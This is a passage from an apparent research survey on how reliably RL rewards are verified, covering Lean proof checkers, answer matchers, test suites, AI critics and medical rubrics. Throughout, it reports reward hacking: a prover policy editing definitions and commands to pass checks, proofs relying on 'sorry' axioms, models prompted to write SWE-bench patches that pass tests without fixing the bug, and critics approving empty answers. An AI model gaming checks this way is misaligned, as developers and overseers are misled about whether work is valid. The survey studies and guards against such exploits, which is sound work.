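The kernel is only one part of the software that turns a policy's output into a reward. Other programs extract the proof, insert it into a file, compare the theorem with the original, run Lean and read the result. A mistake in any of them can give the policy a reward without a valid proof.

Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean allowed one command to report success for a theorem that had not passed the usual kernel check. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, involved this bug. Vamshi and Yang (2026) report more cases in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. Lean lets users mark a missing proof with "sorry", and evaluation software normally searches for it. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American university competition, some proofs by the smaller DeepSeek prover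 compiled and passed this search but still depended on the axiom behind "sorry".

Vamshi and Yang traced the axioms behind every proof and discarded 4 to 19 apparent successes, depending on the search method and the number of attempts. For comparison, another model in the study solved 18 to 36 of the 659 problems. They didn't train the prover during these experiments, so its tendency to produce such proofs was already there.

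*LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes a policy that found such loopholes during training. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to stay the same, but the policy could edit everything around the theorem, including definitions and commands. Around step 80, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply. The developers found that the policy was exploiting several gaps in the checks. They wrote a parser that breaks each file into its grammatical parts and checks them for forbidden changes, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward.

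To measure the effect, they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another.

| Proofs that pass | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and comparison of the theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both of these and the new parser | 27.9% | 48.7% |

According to the original checks, the first model had nearly mastered the training problems, but it produced far fewer valid proofs than the second. If the parser's verdict counts as ground truth, the original checks accepted 713 of the first model's 738 invalid attempts, a false positive rate of 97%. They accepted 203 of the second model's 525 invalid attempts, or 39%. The checks were identical, so their false positive rate depended heavily on which model wrote the proofs.

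In the 203 attempts, the second model still wrote many proofs with forbidden elements. This measurement came only 16 steps after the restart, and further training should make such proofs rarer because they no longer earned a reward. The parser counts only the kinds of cheating it recognises, so the true share of valid proofs may be lower for both models.

### Frozen statements and restricted axioms

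Ganguly and colleagues designed their prover, EasyProver, to block these routes. They freeze the file up to and including the theorem's statement, so the prover can change only the proof below it. A separate program called Lean Comparator then compiles the finished file with a copy of Lean that the prover can't modify. It accepts the file only if no proof is missing and every axiom is on an approved list. The prover's own report of success doesn't count, and neither does a successful test in the version of Lean it uses while searching. For tasks the researchers generate themselves, one AI agent writes the statement before another tries to prove it, so the prover can't choose an easier one.

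With these checks in place, EasyProver used an unmodified commercial model, Anthropic's Fable 5, to solve 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems. It also proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about computer programs, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. Because the model wasn't trained against these checks, the results don't show how well the checks would hold up over thousands of training steps in which exploiting any remaining gap earned a reward.

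Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend Comparator, but note that it doesn't catch every fault. The bug that affected DeepSeek's prover lay deeper in Lean, and only a corrected version of Lean removed it. They advise developers to forbid a shortcut in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as proven. Using it means trusting the entire compiler as well as the small kernel, and known compiler bugs have made it possible to "prove" false statements. They want the strictest checks to apply to the training reward, where LongCat's developers first had too little protection, as well as to the final evaluation.

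Ganguly and colleagues' tasks involve proofs about programs written in Rust, a language that Lean can't reason about directly, so a tool first translates the programs into Lean. The researchers ran both versions on the same inputs and kept a program only if all the outputs agreed. Of 2,356 programming problems, 2,045 produced a program that passed every stage. An accepted proof is certain for the Lean version, but confidence that it applies to the Rust program depends on the translation tool and a finite number of tests.

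### Research results with and without formal proofs

The difference between formal and informal proofs matters for the research mathematics that AI models now produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. To assess a formalised result, a mathematician has to study the definitions, the final statement and the axioms, but Lean's kernel checks the proof. If a result has no formal proof, somebody has to check the whole argument, and even expert reviewers miss mistakes. Zhang mentions a 2012 reinforcement learning paper that passed peer review although one of its main results was entirely wrong.

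Studying the statement can be hard if it depends on definitions that are new to Lean. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), which formalises a result in differential geometry, identifies empty theorems as the most important fault that code can still have after it compiles. A definition can't make Lean's logic inconsistent, but it may describe objects that don't exist, or objects other than the ones mathematicians mean. Lean then accepts a theorem that is true only because it applies to nothing, or one that is about the wrong objects.

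The project used several checks against this. The AI agents that wrote the Lean code regularly audited new parts for errors of meaning. The code initially assumed some results from the literature, and a separate agent running GPT-6 Astra spent several hours looking for counterexamples to them. This agent also tried to prove the conjecture in the next dimension, which the researchers believed to be out of reach. Success would have suggested that the assumptions were too strong or contradictory. The researchers then had the assumed results proved in Lean one by one and checked the main statements themselves.

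None of these steps gives the certainty that the kernel gives about a proof. An agent that searches for a contradiction and finds none may have missed one. But people had to inspect only a limited number of statements, which is much less work than checking every line of a long proof.

### Answer keys mostly reject too much

Most training on mathematics uses a simpler method, in which a program extracts the final answer from the policy's text and compares it with a key. Gupta and Joshi summarise measurements of these programs. On mathematics problems, the programs had a precision of at least 0.99, so at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

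Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to mathematics problems and half are correct. A matcher with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.9 accepts 450 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones, and rejects 50 correct ones. Its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is about 1%. In general science the false negative rate is between 42% and 65%, so a matcher can reject more correct answers than it accepts. A likely reason is that science answers are often phrases or quantities with units, which can be written in many acceptable ways.

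Rejected answers are therefore worth rechecking. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and most of the wrong rejections came from differences in language, format or notation. The matcher's settings also make a large difference. In another audit, four configurations checked the same correct answers, each written differently from the key but proven equal to it, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the answers.

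Strictness also depends on how a program extracts the final answer, and changing the extraction method can shift scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points. Two training runs with nominally the same verifiable reward may therefore use quite different rewards, so a report that omits the configuration leaves out important information.

Answer matchers also produce false positives. One audited configuration accepted numbers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. Such an error is rare overall but happens every time the condition applies, and Gupta and Joshi find that such consistency can matter more in training than the average error rate.

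The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. When one group of researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, 16.4% turned out to be correct and had been rejected because of gaps in the key or failures of the comparison. In a sample of tasks that asked for database queries, 62% contained annotation errors. No matcher can correct for errors or gaps in the key, because it uses the key as the standard for correctness.

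### Test suites make both kinds of error

A test runs a program on a particular input and checks the result. If ten tests for a sorting function include no list with repeated numbers, a function that drops duplicates would pass. More tests reduce the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, by a factor of 80, models' scores fell by up to 28.9%.

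Training environments for software engineering use larger programs. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, the policy receives a description of a problem in a real software project and must write a patch that fixes it. Each task comes with tests and a reference patch that solves the problem. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these tasks and asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the patches that passed alongside the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs per task, and counted a task as hackable if any of them behaved differently from the reference patch.

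| Model that wrote the patches | Tasks where an accepted patch behaved differently from the reference | Tasks where it did so on an input stated in the problem description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The comparison with the reference patch matters because a model that tries to write a wrong patch sometimes writes a correct one. Without that comparison, the first figure would have been 28.6%. The last column gives stronger evidence of error, since two good solutions may behave differently in cases that the description leaves open. The tasks came from the beginning of the dataset and covered only two projects, so the percentages may not hold for the whole set. But the difference between the two models again shows that a checker's error rate depends on what it checks.

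These models were trying to get wrong patches accepted. Rajan examined how often wrong patches pass without such instructions, using solutions that other researchers had selected for passing their tests and then used to train a coding model. Of 873 solutions that differed in wording from the reference, 19.4% gave a different result in a case that the problem description covered. A model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review gave a plausible range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled the cases, so this range also depends on AI judgement. Some of the wrong fixes handled only particular values from the tests, so the training data contained examples of reward hacking.

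*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, some for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach and others that could expose plausible but incorrect patches. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously accepted patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

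Some of those rejections may be mistaken, since stricter tests can check for details that the task never specified. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of another collection of programming tasks, which found that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones were really wrong. Rajan had a model write new tests to catch faulty patches, and 61.9% of these tests also rejected the reference patch. Running every new test on a known solution catches such obvious errors, but it can't show that the test would accept a different correct solution.

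The original tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, a result that Rajan contrasts with his own. Because of how OpenAI selected the tasks, this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks make up at least 16% of its 500 tasks. A model trained on such a task gets no reward for a correct solution that the tests reject, and may learn to follow the test writer's arbitrary choices.

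Repairs take much work and may leave gaps. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, the maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan's models then found accepted patches with deviant behaviour in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Stronger checks are possible, at least in some fields. In a set of scientific computing tasks, an AI agent that looked for weaknesses didn't get a wrong solution accepted in any of 61 cases.

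### What "verifiable" means for each checker

All three kinds of checker rely on judgements that people or models made when they wrote the formal statement, the answer key or the tests. The more completely those materials describe the task, the stronger the evidence that an accepted answer is correct.

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What a rejection establishes | What somebody still has to judge |
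|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker with secure surrounding software | The formal statement follows from the permitted axioms | This attempt is not a complete formal proof | Whether the statement and its definitions express the intended claim |
| Answer matcher | The program treats the final answer as equal to the key | The program did not recognise the answer as equal | Whether the key is right and the reasoning sound |
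| Test suite | The program behaved as required in the tested cases | At least one result differed from what the tests require | Whether the tests cover the task and allow every correct solution |

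## How often do AI critics misjudge answers whose correctness is known?

AI critics are most useful on tasks where no rule or test can determine whether an answer is good, but their mistakes are also hard to detect on those tasks. Researchers therefore test critics mainly on tasks that have an answer key, such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

### An AI critic and a rule checker on MATH-500

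In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a rule checker and an AI critic on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500. The rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones (10.4% of all 500). The AI critic accepted 168 wrong answers (33.6%) and rejected 81 correct ones (16.2%).

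Gupta and Joshi repeat the last two percentages as the critic's false positives and false negatives, but they are shares of all 500 answers. A false positive rate counts only the wrong answers, and Cai and colleagues don't state how many there were. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong, and the false positive rate was at least 40%. By the same reasoning, the false negative rate was at least 24%. Both rates can't be at their minimum together. The critic's discrimination is highest if 205 answers were correct:

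J = 1 − 81/205 − 168/295 = 0.035

The critic was therefore hardly better than a coin toss on these answers, regardless of how many were actually correct. If the real error rates had been 33.6% and 16.2%, J would have been 0.50.

In one of the accepted cases, the model had to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100. It copied the sum incorrectly and then printed a long row of empty answer boxes. The result is probably extreme, because the critic may have been a small model. Cai and colleagues call it only an "LLM verifier", but the verifier they name elsewhere in the study has 1.5 billion weights.

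Some critics mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. It accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in this test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. A reward model produces a score, so its error rates also depend on the threshold set for accepting an answer.

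AceMath's J of 0.59 is almost the same as that of the earlier example critic, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. But if a policy is right 40% of the time, 95% of the answers AceMath accepts would be correct, compared with 67% for the other critic. AceMath would also reject many more correct answers, which matters if they are rare. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off between keeping more correct answers and keeping fewer wrong ones.

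The newest models erred towards rejection in a related task, writing programs that check the work of AI agents. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on this task, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. Averaged over the models, they accepted 79% of valid solutions on tasks about calling software tools, but only 40% on coding tasks. The models wrote checkers instead of giving verdicts themselves, so these rates don't carry over directly to critics. But they fit Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the direction of a judge's errors depends more on what it examines and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

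### Position, length and confident style

A critic is biased if its verdicts depend on something unrelated to quality. Position bias is the easiest to detect, because a researcher can swap two answers without changing either one. If the critic prefers the first answer in both orders, its verdict came from the position. DeepSeek's engineers averaged over both orders, which cancels the preference but gives no information about which answer in such a pair is better.

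The effect of length is harder to isolate because adding or cutting text can also change an answer's content. A longer answer may score higher for its length or for including a step that the shorter one omits. The increasing length of answers in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop is therefore a reason to suspect that their critic was rewarding length, but doesn't prove it.

Researchers can test whether style affects a critic's judgment by rewording an answer while keeping its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe such a test on a *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of a solution. After a policy had trained against this model, rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward. Rewording should not remove gains that come from better reasoning, so a large part of the gain came from how the answers sounded. A confident, orderly presentation can mislead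 critics in the same way, since it normally accompanies correct work but a language model can easily produce it for incorrect work too.

### Does a critic favour its own answers?

A critic that votes for its own answers may do so because they are better. Looking only at questions where its answer was wrong rules out this explanation. But a critic that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to judge answers to it, and will then sometimes pick its own answer by guessing.

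Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed an experiment that separates the two. They gave a critic its own wrong answer together with a better one from another model and recorded the probability that it would choose its own. Then they replaced the critic's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and measured again. The critic is equally ignorant in both cases, so only the difference counts as self-preference. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension with known answers, three critics gave these results:

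| Critic | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Difference from choosing another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

After the comparison, only Llama 4 Scout still shows self-preference, at less than a fifth of the size suggested by the first column. The other two critics were slightly harder on their own mistakes than on those of other models, although their results in the first column also look like strong self-preference.

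When Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the reported effects lost statistical significance. Their most prominent figure, 89.6%, is hard to use because its meaning differs between the abstract and the introduction. Some effects remained large, such as Gemma-2-9B's self-preference of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. But three AI models had voted on which AlpacaEval answers were better, so the ground truth could share the biases under study. The experiment shows that some critics favour their own answers, and that earlier estimates often counted a critic's inability to judge as favouritism.

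The rest may be a preference for familiar text. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of written feedback in education, cites earlier evidence that the preference persists when a different model judges. Results in *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests critics on detecting fabricated citations, are compatible with this. Three AI critics caught between 66% and 73% of the fakes written by a language model, but at least 92% of those in an adversarial set. The language model's fakes could also have been more plausible.

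The distinction matters when a model grades itself. If it gave all its own answers the same bonus, GRPO would cancel the bonus by subtracting the group's average, since every answer in the group comes from the same policy. A preference for familiar text would not cancel, because some samples are more typical of the model than others and would receive higher scores whether or not they were right.

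### Approval for answers without content

Some critics have approved answers that contain no solution at all. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of such answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All four models are from 2024. Larger critics did not consistently have lower false positive rates. When other researchers searched for texts that a particular critic was susceptible to, they raised the rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of critic and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer succeeded less often, in 27.5% to 58% of cases for critics based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma.

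In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, simple patterns fooled up to 77.9% of the time critics that write out their reasoning, while critics that directly output a score were robust to them. Ordinary test sets contain few empty answers, so a critic can do well on them and still approve an empty answer.

The closest evidence on 2026 models again comes from *VerifierBench*, which included attempts to get invalid work accepted. On tasks about the state of a system, the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted none of these attempts, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions. On coding tasks, the programs written by 17 of the 19 models accepted no attacks, yet these models' overall scores ranged from very good to worse than useless. Because a program that rejects everything would also withstand every attack, these results provide little evidence about general reliability. They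 also don't show how often the same models would approve an empty answer if they read it themselves.

### Why nine critics can amount to two votes

One way to compensate for unreliable critics is to ask several and take a majority vote. If nine critics each misjudged 20% of answers and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only about 2% of answers.

Now suppose that one answer in ten has a feature that makes all nine critics misjudge it, such as a familiar method that doesn't apply to the problem. On the remaining answers, each critic errs independently 11% of the time. Each critic still misjudges about 20% of answers overall, but the majority is now wrong on just over 10%. Adding more critics can't lower this figure below 10%, because the same feature misleads them too.

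A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss. For k critics whose errors have an average correlation r,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

The correlation, r, is 0 if the critics' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all err on exactly the same answers. In the example, r is 0.44, so nine critics are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured almost the same value on real models. The panel of nine critics from seven developers included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, each critic decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 people. Individual critics were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective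 votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of critics would not exceed 2.6 effective votes.

All nine critics were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. Kohli estimated that independent critics with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94% by majority vote, even after accounting for some pairs being harder than others. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single critic outperformed the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

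However, Kohli used the human labels to identify the best critic. A developer without such labels might pick a poor one, and a panel gives some protection against that. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings, since people often disagree about how two sentences relate. But the panel had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench too, where critics choose the better of two answers.

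*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat milder result for ten open-weight critics, whose combined votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two critics that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing models reduces the correlation between critics' errors, but much of it remains, presumably because developers train on similar text with similar methods.

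Shared errors also make agreement between critics weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Two critics in *HALLMARK* gave the same verdict on 894 of 1,119 citations, and both were wrong on 274 of these (31%), mostly because they flagged genuine citations as fake. Each critic alone was wrong on an average of 35% of the citations, so a developer who kept only the cases where both agreed would have improved accuracy by four percentage points. Kohli's panel of nine critics did better, with 90.9% of its unanimous verdicts correct, but if the critics' errors had been independent, those verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

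### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

A critic's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and the other was GPT-4o. The critics saw no reference solution and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

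On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer. In all three fields, nearly all critics rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers when these came from stronger models. Critics also accepted slightly more of the stronger models' correct answers, but this can't make up for the additional wrong answers they accepted. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's work would be only 0.17.

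Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to differences in the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious calculation errors. Stronger models more often overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution reads well. When another AI model searched the answers for superficial errors, it found fewer in those from stronger models. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, because the fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its answers marked wrong that are actually correct.

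More capable critics also struggled to judge solutions written by strong models. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems, including their own. All three were better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than errors by the other two. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, so it recognised most correct steps but could not find the stronger models' mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's. This difference could be self-preference, or Gemini may be better at following its own reasoning.

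Problem difficulty mainly affects how critics judge correct answers. Critics rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi take from the study by Zhou and colleagues. A critic without a reference solution often solves the problem itself and compares the answer with its own. If its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer for being different. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. In training, critics are therefore most likely to reject correct answers on problems the policy seldom solves.

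### What a benchmark score predicts

Critics that solve more problems themselves are generally better judges. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the two abilities on problems of medium difficulty, so a benchmark can help a developer choose among critics for such problems. On hard mathematics problems, the advantage mostly disappeared. The average of the acceptance rate on correct answers and the rejection rate on wrong ones levelled off at around 0.65, equivalent to a J of 0.3. When a strong model had written the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

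A critic's score also depends on the mix of answers in the benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B would have rejected four times as large a share of wrong answers in a test set from Llama-3.1-8B as in one from Qwen3-32B. A policy's answers get stronger during training, so a measurement taken at the start may overstate the critic's later accuracy. To estimate that later accuracy, someone has to determine independently whether a sample of the policy's newer answers are correct.

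Benchmarks can also miss rare errors. Suppose a certain kind of wrong answer always wins the critic's approval but makes up only one in 10,000 of the policy's answers. A benchmark of 1,000 answers from the policy has a 90% chance of containing no example. In a training run the size of R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million answers, the policy would produce about 530 examples even if they never became more common, and each time it is rewarded for one, it becomes more likely to produce another. Gupta and Joshi therefore suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but they note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

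## Why do open-ended tasks still depend on human judgement?

Essays, career advice and research proposals have no answer key, unlike mathematics problems. Some parts of an open-ended answer can still be checked against facts. A doctor can look up whether a medical answer gives the right dose. But it takes judgement to decide whether the answer should open with a warning, how many rare conditions it should mention and whether a frightened patient would understand it. The overall verdict depends on how much weight each of these gets.

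On open-ended tasks, researchers treat people's verdicts as the ground truth and consider a critic accurate if it agrees with them. But people disagree with each other, which limits what researchers can learn from the comparison. If two doctors agree on 80% of answers, a critic that agrees with one of them on 80% may be as good as the other doctor, or it may make quite different mistakes.

### Agreement on research proposals

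Research proposals are a hard case, because a flaw in a plan may become obvious only after months of experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can find such flaws in advance. The researchers extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Each proposal included a hypothesis and the planned experiments but not the results. Based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the papers, 641 proposals were sound and 458 unsound. The reviewers had also seen the results, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone.

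The published percentages imply the following agreement with the 12 researchers:

| Source of the verdict | Same verdict as the researcher | Accepted, of plans the researchers found sound | Accepted, of plans they found unsound | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reviewers | 260 of 327 (79.5%) | 80.2% | 20.7% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 237 of 327 (72.5%) | 69.8% | 26.6% | 0.43 |
| Rejecting every proposal | 241 of 327 (73.7%) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

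GPT-5.4 had the best overall score of the 12 models under standard instructions. But a critic that rejected every proposal would have agreed with the researchers slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did, because the researchers found most of the plans unsound. A simple agreement rate can therefore make a useless critic look good. GPT-5.4 was clearly better than such a critic at telling sound plans from unsound ones, though still clearly worse than the reviewers.

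The figure for human agreement is uncertain. Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling scores or widely differing reviewer scores, so agreement on ordinary submissions is probably lower. But the reviewers knew the results and the researchers didn't, which would have reduced agreement between them. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the study doesn't show how often two people with the same information would agree.

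### Most models approve too many plans

Across all 1,099 proposals, the 12 models accepted an average of 91.8% of the sound ones and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues call this an optimism bias. It doesn't depend much on whose verdicts count as the ground truth. When the verdicts came from the researchers who saw only the plans, the models still accepted 64.8% of the unsound proposals.

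Telling the models to be stricter mostly raised their threshold for acceptance and didn't help them tell good proposals from bad ones. When the instructions said to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the average false positive rate fell to 19.9%, but the models now accepted only 36.2% of the sound proposals. Average discrimination (J) hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.16. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score under the original instructions, rejected every proposal under the stricter ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with J rising from 0.25 to 0.39.

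Ho and colleagues also looked for other explanations for the models' leniency. A system that searched the scientific literature before judging still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting. Models that could not have seen the 2026 papers in training were just as lenient on them. But the models respond to the content of a plan. When the researchers replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models seem to struggle with subtler flaws, such as an unfair comparison, which are also the ones a researcher would most want help with. The study appeared in May 2026, so newer models may do better.

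### How a rubric becomes a reward

Instead of asking for one overall verdict, developers can divide the judgement into smaller questions. They write a rubric for each question in the training set, and each criterion gets a weight, which is negative if it describes something undesirable. The critic reads the policy's answer and decides for every criterion whether it applies. A program then calculates the reward:

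reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs

Suppose a man asks what to do about pressure in his chest that started 20 minutes ago and is spreading to his left arm. Answer A tells him in two sentences to call an ambulance because he may be having a heart attack. Answer B is a page long. It discusses heart attacks, other causes and a healthier diet, and recommends seeing a doctor this week.

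| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance at once | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +4 | Met | Met |
| Names other possible causes | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to lower the long-term risk | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests driving himself to hospital | −4 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Reward | | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 |

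Answer B leaves out the only urgent advice and still gets the same reward. If it met one more criterion for optional information, it would score higher, and GRPO would then train the policy to write more answers like it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as the main weakness of rubric rewards in medicine. In one example, the advice to call the emergency number comes only after 2,165 characters. During training, the policy's answers covered more of the rubric but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, according to physicians' criteria not used in training. The paper proposes grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a specified failure. If the ambulance and heart attack criteria formed such a group, Answer B would also lose the four points for mentioning a heart attack,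 and its reward would fall to 0.50.

The quality of a rubric also depends on who writes it and what information they have. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The score rose to 35.9 when the training rubrics were written using reference answers.

A rubric reward can go wrong in two other ways. The critic may misapply a criterion. For example, it might accept Answer B's advice to see a doctor as a call for an ambulance, which would raise the answer's reward to 1.0. The rubric may also omit something important. If Answer B contained invented statistics, this rubric would not penalise them, however carefully the critic applied it.

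### When the critic misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers using the same rubrics as the critic. The researchers looked at criteria that the critic accepted but had rejected 25 steps earlier, and counted the new acceptance as wrong if all three panel members rejected the criterion.

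| Critic used in training | Wrong share of newly credited criteria: medicine | Wrong share: science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak critic, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores for the same answers levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion weights showed a similar rise in wrong credits on the medical questions. Wrong credits may have risen partly because the policy was running out of real improvements, so errors made up more of what remained. But the policy's score on HealthBench, an outside test, also fell from a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong critic reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

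The two critics made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the critic gave full credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related but different statement. These shares are approximate because GPT-5.4 described each of the 53,447 errors and a smaller model sorted them.

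All the verdicts in this experiment came from AI models. To see how far the models could stand in for people, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria. They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures and reaches 100 when all verdicts match. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about as high as human experts score against each other in the studies that Mahmoud and colleagues cite. The strong critic scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3, a small difference given how differently the two training runs went.

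The panel members agreed with one another far more, on 95% to 97% of criteria. This figure comes from a different set of answers and isn't a macro-F1 score, so the two can't be compared exactly. But the gap suggests that the models share some judgements that the experts don't.

### When the rubric omits what matters

A better critic didn't solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong critic, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so weak critics can't explain the reversal.

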